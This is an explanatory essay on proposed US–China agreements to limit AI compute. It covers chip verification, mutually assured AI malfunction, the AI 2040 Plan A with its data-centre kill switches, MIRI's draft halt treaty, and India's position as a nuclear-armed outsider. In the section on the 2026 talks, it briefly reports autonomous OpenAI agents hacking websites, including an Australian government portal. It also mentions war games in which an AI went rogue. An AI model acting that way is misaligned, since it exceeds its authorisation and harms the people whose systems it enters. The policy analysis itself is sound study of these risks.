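# India and other middle powers in a US–China agreement on AI compute

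## What an AI compute regime would be, and where things stand between Washington and Beijing

An AI compute regime is a set of rules between states on who may own, build or use large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence, with ways to check and enforce those rules. Computing power, or *compute*, is the processing needed to train and run AI models, and nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Researchers have proposed that the United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI compute, agree on such rules so that neither races the other to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In some versions, each government also keeps the ability to wreck the other's data centres if the deal collapses. As of early December 2026, no such agreement existed. Most of the proposals are for an agreement between only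 these two countries, which would also affect India and other states rich or capable enough to matter, though they would not have negotiated it.

### Why chips and not code

Building a capable model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so an engineer can carry them out of a building on a drive. The same is true of a finished model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that an inspector can count, a customs officer can stop, and an owner can't duplicate.

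Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. A government can therefore learn much about how many advanced chips exist from the order books of a few companies, though several of those companies are outside both the United States and China.

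The size of frontier training runs also makes them easier to detect. California's Senate Bill 53 treats a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A chip of the H100 class, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run uses perhaps 40 per cent of that capacity. One such chip would need some 8,000 years to reach the threshold. To reach it in a hundred days, a developer needs roughly 29,000 chips, which with their cooling draw about 40 megawatts, or about as much as 30,000 American homes. A site that large needs a grid connection and a cooling plant, and satellites can photograph both.

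A chip count is an imperfect measure of a country's AI capacity. Chips can be smuggled, and American authorities are investigating a chip-industry executive over possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chips can also be used from another country. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that when the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on 16 November 2026, it included overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, so a fixed limit on chips becomes less restrictive over time even if everyone obeys it.

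A regime would need to do more than count chips. A count would establish who owns them but not what they are doing, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Verification, meaning the inspections, records and technical monitoring by which one state checks that another keeps its commitments, would therefore also have to cover how chips are used. A monitored data centre is meant to make this possible. It is a licensed site where other parties can audit the use of the chips. AI 2040, a published scenario that includes a deal of this sort, calls it a "whitesite".

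### Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by sabotage

Verification lets a government detect cheating by its rival, but an agreement also needs a way to make cheating unattractive. These proposals usually rely on deterrence, which means convincing a rival that taking a forbidden step would leave it worse off than restraint would.

The familiar kind of deterrence works by threat of punishment. A nuclear-armed state threatens to retaliate after an attack rather than promising to stop it. Suppose an attacker expects to gain B from striking and believes the victim will retaliate with probability q, inflicting harm P. The threat deters the attacker when q × P is greater than B. Because P is the loss of the attacker's cities, q can be fairly small.

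Sabotage deters a government by making it less likely to gain from a forbidden AI project. A rival could disable the project by cyberattack, by tampering with equipment or, as a last resort, by bombing a data centre. The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rival states already deter one another from seizing AI dominance because each can sabotage the other's projects. Let s be the chance that the rival notices the project in time and disables it, B the value the government places on superintelligence, and K the cost of the attempt. A government that weighs only these things will hold back when (1 − s) × B is less than K. If it thinks superintelligence is worth a hundred times the cost of trying, s has to exceed 99 per cent. That would be difficult to achieve, and the rival would need to know where the project's computers are.

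Timing separates the two kinds as well. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event. Sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, on a judgement about how close somebody else's laboratory has got, and such a judgement can be wrong. Nuclear stability also depends on weapons that *survive* a first strike, in submarines for instance, whereas a balance of sabotage depends on data centres staying exposed, which gives each side a reason to hide or harden them. Sabotage does have one real advantage. It costs far less than a nuclear exchange, so a threat to carry it out is easier to believe. (It is easier to carry out by mistake, too.)

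Under mutually assured compute destruction, each party can destroy or disable the other's AI data centres if the deal breaks down. Doing so would stop the other's AI project. It would also punish a country that runs much of its economy on AI, which would lose the machines that do that work.

All of this reasoning covers only two countries. A third country with enough chips would add more sites to find, and its government might also search for sites in the other two.

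### Middle powers, and why India is an odd one

"Middle power" here means a state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or military strength to affect the outcome. Schwab and colleagues note that international-relations scholars define the term in different ways: by material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, or how a state's diplomats describe it. Writers on AI governance have used the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the two countries that build frontier models.

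Schwab and colleagues object that a wealth test excludes countries whose rules matter, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in their sample. They instead define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, regional influence or regulation that gives it some leverage over how others deploy models there. They use the California threshold as the dividing line, which makes France and Canada boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models that fall below it on estimated compute. On this account, middle powers all have to govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax.

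That definition suits a study of domestic regulation better than a study of deterrence, because it leaves out whether a state has an army. No Indian company is known to have trained a model above the California threshold, so India easily meets the definition. But the textbook middle power is something like Canada or Australia, an ally of a larger state that gets its way through institutions. India has nuclear weapons, some 1.4 billion people and a declared policy of strategic autonomy, which means choosing its partners and policies issue by issue. It also never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises only states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India first tested in 1974. It has spent half a century outside an arms regime that more powerful states designed, and anyone planning to press India into a compute deal, or to disable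 a data centre on Indian soil, has to consider both that history and its nuclear weapons.

### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the first two summits, in Beijing in May and Washington in September, produced mostly trade initiatives, including a "Board of Trade" to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

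On 24 September, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations that month (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). It was the first through this channel, as officials of the two governments had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the new dialogue. Economic officials are therefore in charge, which may be why the subject moved forward at all, but it also means that disputes over tariffs and chip sales can hold up progress on AI.

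At the Washington summit, the leaders approved a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* found the two governments' accounts similar except in one word. China's foreign ministry wrote of a "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the whole field. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the White House maintained both leaders had agreed to use the term, but official Chinese statements in English still used "artificial intelligence" in November. This small difference can mislead, because the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers AI in general, and nobody has announced that its subject is whether to build machines smarter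 than people.

The incident channel is the more concrete item. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times explainer, asked how Beijing or Washington would assure the other after such an episode that no deliberate attack was under way. This is close to the central worry for any scheme that relies on sabotage, because the target may not be able to tell a runaway agent from a saboteur. A hotline could help if the text defines an incident and names who sits at each end, which Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, called the real questions. The hotline would connect only Washington and Beijing, leaving out Australia, whose portal the agents entered.

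After the summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an ambitious agenda for the next round of talks. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* called for a shared system for grading AI risks and firm rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what the consequences are for failing to report. It also called for more countries to have a voice in the discussion, but did not specify which countries or how they would be included.

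Bessent described a milder version in a speech on 10 November, with exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, on keeping human judgement in command, and on the alert channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was operating. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department announced the new chip restrictions.

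Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, carried in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when negotiators would start on them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

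Bessent described the one specific commitment, telling CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In the same interview he referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major military" actions, which are very different promises. VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026) added in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. Biden and Xi had already made a narrower agreement in November 2024, on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

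udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gave 27 November as the date for the AI exchange due by November and again placed it within the trade mechanism. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese financial press, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. In early December it was still unconfirmed whether officials had met on the 27th, and no result was known. The leaders touched on AI in their Shenzhen conversation, but that probably doesn't count as the working session promised in the September agreement. A delay of a few weeks would mean little, since udn's account of the September understanding allowed for any date in the fourth quarter.

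### Nothing here limits compute

The year's diplomacy has produced almost none of the parts of a compute regime. The two governments have announced no ceiling on chips or training runs, no inspections and no penalty for breaking a promise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in the Straits Times explainer, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The understanding on military decisions concerns how commanders use AI and would not prevent a state from doubling its data centres every year.

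The existing limits on compute are American and unilateral. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the best that Chinese buyers could get under licence in November, and few were ordering it because China is developing competing chips. According to Mint, the interim Commerce rule also increased scrutiny of processor exports to several other countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Beijing responded by threatening countermeasures. Such controls work against a future regime in one respect, because the more they push China towards its own chip industry, the less anyone can learn from a few companies' order books.

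They also reach well beyond China. At his press conference on 20 November, Trump said "we're not going to allow" American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that try. If he follows through, governments that had hoped to host American data centres will have more reason to care about this ban than about the guardrails.

American compute policy already affects the states outside the talks, which have no part in making it, even though no joint regime exists yet. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit compute, three questions would arise: whether leaving other states out weakens the deterrence the agreement depends on, what middle powers could do inside the arrangement or against it, and what they would ask for in return for joining.

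## The case for a deal between the United States and China alone

The case for a two-party deal rests on the premise that only the United States and China have enough chips to build superintelligence soon. If so, an agreement between them would remove most of the danger, and each additional government would slow the talks. Three texts develop this view but propose very different terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the two countries already deter each other and should take steps to keep that deterrence stable. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, they sign a detailed deal and continue building AI under it. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California drafted an agreement in November 2025 that would stop this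 development altogether.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not require a signed agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a government's rival came close to superintelligence, the government would have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, because the rival might either keep control of the system and gain overwhelming power or lose control and put everyone in danger. The rival can foresee this, so it has little to gain from racing for dominance, especially if, as they think, a large training run is fairly easy to disrupt.

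A follow-up post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), concedes that a state with superintelligence would gain complete power over the others only if it could also overcome their nuclear weapons. The post calls this "a high bar" but describes several ways it might happen. If none of them would work, governments have less to gain from racing and less to fear from a rival who races.

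Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state begins by spying, then may turn to covert sabotage, perhaps by having hackers quietly corrupt a training run or an insider tamper with the model. Next come open cyberattacks on the cooling systems and power plants that a data centre relies on, and then strikes on the data centre itself, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect to be unnecessary. In the last step, the state threatens targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this escalation ladder known in advance, so that neither side mistakes a disabled cooling plant for the start of a war. They also want data centres far from cities.

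The post's plan for other countries is mostly to keep large amounts of compute away from terrorists and rogue states. Terrorists have no data centres to lose, so nobody can deter them by threatening one. Every government would keep track of its own high-end chips and stop smugglers from getting them. The post argues that powerful states would welcome this in one another, much as the United States has an interest in Russia knowing where its own fissile material is. India fits this plan rather badly. It isn't one of the two AI powers, and few people would call it a rogue state, so its main job would be to track its own chips and keep them from smugglers.

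Even between two states, MAIM's red lines are hard to define. Two governments may well disagree about whether a laboratory is making a bid for dominance, particularly when the laboratory describes its new model as a product for office workers. A government that doesn't know where the line is can cross it by accident. Defenders of MAIM can answer that its escalation ladder makes precise red lines less important, since an uncertain state can begin with a small act of sabotage and see how its rival responds. That helps only if the rival interprets the small attack as a warning about AI and nothing more.

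Poor visibility is harder to fix, because satellites can't detect a better algorithm. MAIM relies on espionage for this, and spies may learn quite a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI 2040 team, said in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he assumes Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies. This is his guess, and even if he is right, American agencies may not see as clearly into Chinese laboratories. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose making data centres more transparent to rival governments. But governments would first have to negotiate who may inspect what, and that would already take them some way towards a deal.

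### The AI 2040 deal, step by step

The AI Futures Project calls its deal Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments act just in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that talks fail in other branches of the scenario because the United States refuses to let China check US compliance, which China finds unacceptable. Plan A therefore lets each country inspect the other.

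In *Executive summary*, a digest of the plan, the blogger hardlyworking1 writes that each country first declares its compute, and the whole world then pauses new training runs while the negotiators work. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but isn't a listed co-author, explained what happens next in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

The two governments begin with the supply of new chips. They tell the few companies that design AI chips, and the few factories that make them, to ship only to licensed customers, and they send inspectors to check. Alexander thinks this part is easy because the companies are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The Dutch and South Korean governments might dispute that description, but Washington has already persuaded the Dutch to restrict what ASML sells to China, which gives the claim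 some support.

Existing chips would take more work to locate. Most of them sit in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors would trace the others through the chip companies' sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's team estimates that these methods would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo estimated that about 99 per cent of useful AI compute sits in large data centres owned by big companies. Both figures come from modelling, and nobody has tried such a search.

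Smuggling could undermine a deal between the two countries. Kokotajlo describes a case in which China sincerely wants a deal but can't account for its chips, because many were smuggled in and the government doesn't know where they went. American negotiators would then suspect a secret project. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

Home devices hardly matter by comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the scenario's estimate that training a single frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. No government could do that in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than home devices.

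The two governments then move the chips they have found to monitored data centres, where each side's auditors can confirm that the other's monitoring equipment works. 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the extra cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent, which is small for an industry of this size. Time may be a bigger problem than cost. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years, but Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the project's own assessment that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring had either not started or was not on track. The scenario nevertheless moves from early prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's AI compute in about three years.

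Companies would also have to publish how they train their models and post logs of their research online as the work happens. Customers' conversations would stay private, and companies would not release the weights. Kokotajlo prefers this to occasional visits by government auditors, because a company could do a lot in the month between visits. An auditor might also miss a dangerous experiment that its designers present as safety research, whereas engineers at a rival company would probably recognise it and have every reason to complain.

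Finally, the two governments cap how capable a model may be. They raise the cap in both countries at the same time and rate, quite quickly in the early 2030s, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. During this pause, researchers use models at that level to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The shared cap removes much of the reason to race, since a faster laboratory would only reach the limit sooner.

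As a worst case, Kokotajlo's team supposes that China uses the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors don't find to train the most dangerous military AI it can. In the branch that follows this secret project, it has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips, against some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of the world total goes to AI research, so the open projects have roughly two hundred times as much compute as the hidden one. The team calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to win a decisive advantage.

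Kokotajlo's second argument doesn't depend on that calculation. If a small secret site could reach superintelligence in two years, companies' existing giant data centres could do it in a few months, so anyone who fears secret projects that much should fear the present race even more. He is right that a person who fears one should fear the other, but the comparison gets weaker once a deal is in force, because the ceiling stops the open projects but not the secret one. He would adjust the pace of the open projects to keep them ahead. Cheating, or even the suspicion of it, could then push everyone to go faster than they think is safe.

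### Destroying the new data centres

Plan A limits what models can do but lets countries keep building data centres. Kokotajlo's team would rather progress came from more chips than from better algorithms, because nobody can un-invent an algorithm, and under full transparency any hidden project would immediately have access to new ones. More chips also make it easier to choose safer models. If a more trustworthy kind of model needs ten times as much compute, a country whose compute has grown tenfold can supply it.

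The extra chips become a danger if the deal collapses. In Kokotajlo's example, countries that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away by 2033 because of everything they had built in the meantime. Tom Davidson calls this stockpile "dry tinder" and argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the harm it does depends on what would have happened without a deal. If the race was almost certain to end in extinction anyway, a race a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk was 10 per cent and a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, the failed deal could cause the intelligence explosion that the negotiators wanted to prevent.

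AI 2040's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. It would cover only the data centres built since the deal began, so that destroying them would return both powers roughly to where they started. Engineers could design each country's new chips to need a regular code from the rival country, so that either could shut down the other's chips by withholding the code. A cruder method is to put each country's new data centres in a third country such as Canada or Mongolia, within reach of the rival's troops. Kokotajlo suggests using both methods, since some politicians distrust technical devices and others would hate to build abroad.

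A government that destroys its rival's compute should expect to lose its own. Suppose it believes there is a probability p that the rival's project will end in conquest or disaster, causing harm H, and that losing its own new data centres would cause harm L. It has reason to act only when p × H is greater than L. Kokotajlo likes this feature because it means that nobody will destroy an economy over a tariff. But L grows every year as the country does more of its work with AI. While L is a twentieth of H, the government will act on any risk above 5 per cent. Once L reaches a quarter of H, it will tolerate a 20 per cent risk of conquest or disaster.

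Luisa Rodriguez put a version of this objection to Kokotajlo in an interview for 80,000 Hours and credited it to Davidson. Kokotajlo largely accepted it. He could imagine the United States betting that other governments would not act on their threats, and going ahead to superintelligence while they hoped for the best. He thinks even this would improve on the present, because the world would have had several more years to study the safety evidence, and because the other governments would have held back only if the risk looked fairly low to them.

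The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares detecting violations of the deal with nuclear early warning. Radar stations can detect a launch, and each side knows that the other has them. Nuclear deterrence would work much less well if the warning came from a panel of experts who disagreed with each other and had concluded only that someone might have launched. A government deciding whether to destroy a rival's data centres would have to rely on something like that panel. The essay also objects that the parties have no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying compute. Kokotajlo would handle lesser disputes with ordinary diplomatic pressure, including tariffs, but the two governments would still have no agreed way to decide which experiments are too dangerous.

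Friedman worries instead that countries that can lose their most valuable machines at any moment may be tempted to strike first, or to act on a false alarm. The kill switch is probably safer in this respect than sending troops into a data centre, because it is easier to reverse. A government that withholds a code by mistake could presumably send it the next day.

Davidson would avoid the stockpile by banning new data centres while letting algorithms improve. If the deal failed, both powers would have to spend years building data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but worries that new algorithms are more likely than extra chips to break the methods that keep AI under control.

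### An agreement to stop

Scher and colleagues would restrict algorithms as well as compute. Under their draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and developers would have to accept monitoring of any run above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of capacity perform about 6 × 10^15 operations a second, so someone with an undeclared cluster just below the size limit would need around five years to reach 10^24 operations.

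Better algorithms would weaken these limits, so the parties would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is much more intrusive than counting chips because it means policing what scientists work on.

The draft creates an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China. Other states would accept the same limits when they joined, but the two founders would be in charge at the start. Scher and colleagues expect governments to reach such an agreement in gradual stages, starting from the present, and they suggest ways to find existing chips and monitor them.

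A halt is simpler than a rising ceiling because nobody has to decide each year how far to raise the limit. Kokotajlo's team also considered a shutdown, under the name Plan S. His main objection is that it would break down and development would then resume at full speed. But in the online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project called a shutdown a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

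Commenters in the same discussion disagreed about secrecy. One argued that limits on giant data centres won't be enough, because researchers who publish freely may find an algorithm efficient enough to be dangerous on modest hardware. He wanted the two governments to restrict who may learn about advanced AI research and to keep officials in each other's laboratories at all times. Another commenter objected that both governments would then learn of the efficient algorithm, and each could secretly run it on too few chips for the other to notice. A two-party deal therefore works best while dangerous AI still needs a great many chips.

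### How likely the proponents think it is

Plan A's proponents don't expect it to happen. Friedman reports that individual authors put the odds of governments adopting it at 3 to 15 per cent, and that the team sees a chance of about 48 per cent that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. 80,000 Hours puts the odds of adoption at 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. The team may have revised its estimates between the two accounts. Lawfare mentioned in its introduction to a podcast with Kokotajlo that he had already changed his estimate, and Timewell (2026) found corrections to the scenario dated as late as 23 September.

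Together, these figures imply a 2 to 10 per cent chance that governments adopt such a deal and keep it working well for ten years. Kokotajlo also puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under Plan A. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Much of the pessimism about a deal concerns the two powers themselves. Alexander suggests that China would welcome an enforced tie, since it is behind. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that time is on their side and will want a deal only if they come to fear losing control of AI or conclude that they can't catch up. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want one, because it is ahead. Friedman argues that shared fear doesn't settle the question of relative power. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time for its companies to reach the frontier, and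 Washington would find these concessions the hardest to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. Leaving out other countries does nothing to solve this. The events of 2026 give Friedman some support, because the two governments talked throughout the year but didn't publicly discuss any limit on compute.

Kokotajlo answers that political limits can change suddenly. His team has run about a hundred war games, and in quite a few of them the United States and China agreed to unplug their data centres, usually too late, after an AI had already gone rogue. Players in an exercise don't face voters or lose money, so this is weak evidence about what presidents would do. His stronger example is the wartime alliance between Washington and Moscow, which seemed impossible until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

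### Why begin with two

The case for a two-party deal rests mainly on the quantity of compute. If the United States and China hold nearly all of it, a project in any other country would be slow, like the hidden project in the scenario, even if it were open and legal. Alexander takes this view in Astral Codex Ten, writing that no other country "really has the ability to do much with AI". Whether he is right depends on how many chips other countries can gather and how much they could do with them.

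Two governments can also decide faster than a larger group, which matters because Plan A requires repeated decisions about the ceiling. Suppose each government would accept a given change nine times out of ten, independently of the others. Two governments would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, while ten would all accept it only about 35 per cent of the time. Inspections also become harder to manage, since two countries have one relationship between them and ten countries that inspect one another have forty-five. Larger groups can reduce these difficulties by voting and sharing an inspectorate, as the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency do. But they have to set up those institutions first, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years don't think there is time.

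Kokotajlo has since told 80,000 Hours that he wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, and only then asking China to match it. Washington might, for instance, require AI companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks this would also slow Chinese progress, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones.

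He and Alexander differ on the role of other countries. In Alexander's account, the two powers at some point bring them in as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth. Alexander says including them "isn't strictly necessary" and calls it a nice gesture.

Kokotajlo says that the arrangement starts with two countries but "can't really stay that way", because other countries will build AI too and large parts of the chip supply chain lie outside the United States and China. In his account, the two powers consult other governments from the start. Within a year or two, most major countries belong to a body called the Consortium, whose members can see what is happening in the data centres and verify that everyone complies. He admits that "we sort of handwave" how those negotiations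 would go and how much power each country would end up with.

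## The case that leaving out major states makes deterrence less stable

Some supporters of a deal led by the United States and China also warn against limiting it to those two countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They don't claim to know how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, but they conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

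Deterrence between two states is stable when each government expects to do worse by breaking the deal than by keeping it, and when neither feels it must act before it knows what is happening. There are five arguments that states outside the deal would make deterrence less stable, and they depend on different facts. For instance, a country with good universities and no missiles could attract researchers, while a nuclear-armed country with few AI chips could still threaten a data centre.

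### A haven for chips, firms and researchers

If the parties limit what laboratories may do, some companies and researchers will want to move to states outside the deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, has listed problems that outside states could cause, including several of this kind. A company in an outside state would not have to pay for inspections, so it could undercut competitors inside the deal. That prospect would lead companies to lobby their governments not to join. A party could also secretly move banned research to a country where nobody inspects.

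Researchers may be the easiest part of an AI project to move, and a haven would not need many. Scher and colleagues estimate from published lists of contributors that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. Probably only hundreds are critical to building a frontier model. David Luan, who ran Amazon's laboratory for human-level AI, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A country that attracted thirty of them would have at least a fifth of that group.

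Chips are harder to move. Under the draft agreement, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and could also stop them from renting chips over the internet. Chips an outside state already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete. MIRI proposes that members forbid their citizens to fund, teach or supervise banned research anywhere, and arrest those who do. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, so a haven would have to offer higher salaries to recruit them.

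These measures would probably work better on chips than on people. A researcher who has settled in an outside state risks arrest only if she travels, and the algorithms she invents make the host's existing chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project with a hundredth of the compute it needed would have enough in a little over four years. Progress would probably be slower under a deal, because most of the world's researchers would have stopped, and MIRI expects that a state with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Still, a country could get closer to the frontier even if the parties kept every new chip out of it.

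### Doubts about whether restraint is worth it

An outside state could end the deal without building superintelligence. If the parties learned of a serious project there, MIRI expects they would probably try to sabotage it. But a party that had its own chips and wasn't sure the sabotage would work might abandon the agreement and join the race. Governments that foresee this may refuse to sign.

Suppose a government thinks that if it holds back, an outside state has a probability p of getting close to superintelligence, and that the parties would stop that state's project in time with probability q. The government's risk of being overtaken is then p × (1 − q). If p is 30 per cent, the risk is 3 per cent when q is 90 per cent and 15 per cent when q is 50 per cent. If the government also thinks racing carries a 10 per cent chance of an equally bad disaster, it would hold back in the first case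 and race in the second.

The outside project is equally advanced in both cases, and only the parties' confidence that they can stop it differs. This makes India a harder case than most, because the US and China would hesitate much longer before attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

The calculation assumes that winning the race would protect the winner. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could well kill everyone, whoever built it. A government that agreed would gain nothing by racing and would have a very strong reason to attack the outside project. In a footnote about states that stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Scher and colleagues compare an outsider creating a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The same doubt could therefore lead a government to abandon the deal if it believed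 winning would protect it, or to start a war to save the deal if it did not.

States outside the agreement would also make the two main parties more suspicious of each other. American satellites might find a large data centre in a third country without showing who was using it, and some officials would suspect China. Under the draft, members must admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours if the governing council calls for an inspection, but an outside state has not agreed to do so.

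Monitoring states outside the agreement costs money, and each member's share of the work falls as more states join. If two members split the monitoring of twenty outside states, each has ten to watch. If ten of those states join, twelve members split the remaining ten, or fewer than one each. Early members would therefore pay the most, which gives small countries a reason to wait. MIRI expects the United States and China to do much of the early monitoring, which would lower the cost for other early members but leave most of the intelligence gathered in the hands of those two governments.

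### Sabotage by a state that has agreed to nothing

Countries other than the United States and China could also sabotage AI projects. Several have skilled government hackers, and some have long-range missiles. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a defense of MAIM, predicts that "capable nations" would threaten any AI project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival.

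An outside state would also need a motive, which would depend on the type of deal. If Washington and Beijing stopped developing more capable AI, outsiders would have little to sabotage. If they kept developing it together, as in the AI 2040 scenario's Plan A, an outside government might fear that the two would soon dominate everyone else. It could act on that fear without having agreed which targets are off limits, whom to warn, or how to settle a dispute.

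The parties might also attack the outside state. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *TIME* magazine in 2023 that members of an AI moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country that had not signed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that this assumes members can see dangerous progress coming and that destroying the site would stop it.

The draft by Scher and colleagues turns this into a legal procedure. A member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence may respond with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military force, whether or not the project is in a member state. Except in emergencies, it would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacking member would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate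 against a measured attack or treat it as a provocation.

If the country most likely to retaliate never signed, that promise doesn't bind it. The draft also makes it easy for an outsider to become a target, because it presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limit aims at superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 operations that the draft allows. On a literal reading, an Indian company that trained a similar model for Indian languages would be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence, and any member could eventually claim a right to disable the company's computers. Indian officials would have to consider what the text allowed, even though members would surely look at the evidence before they attacked India over a language model. The strikes that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents, in Iraq and Iran,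 were all against states without nuclear weapons, whereas India has them.

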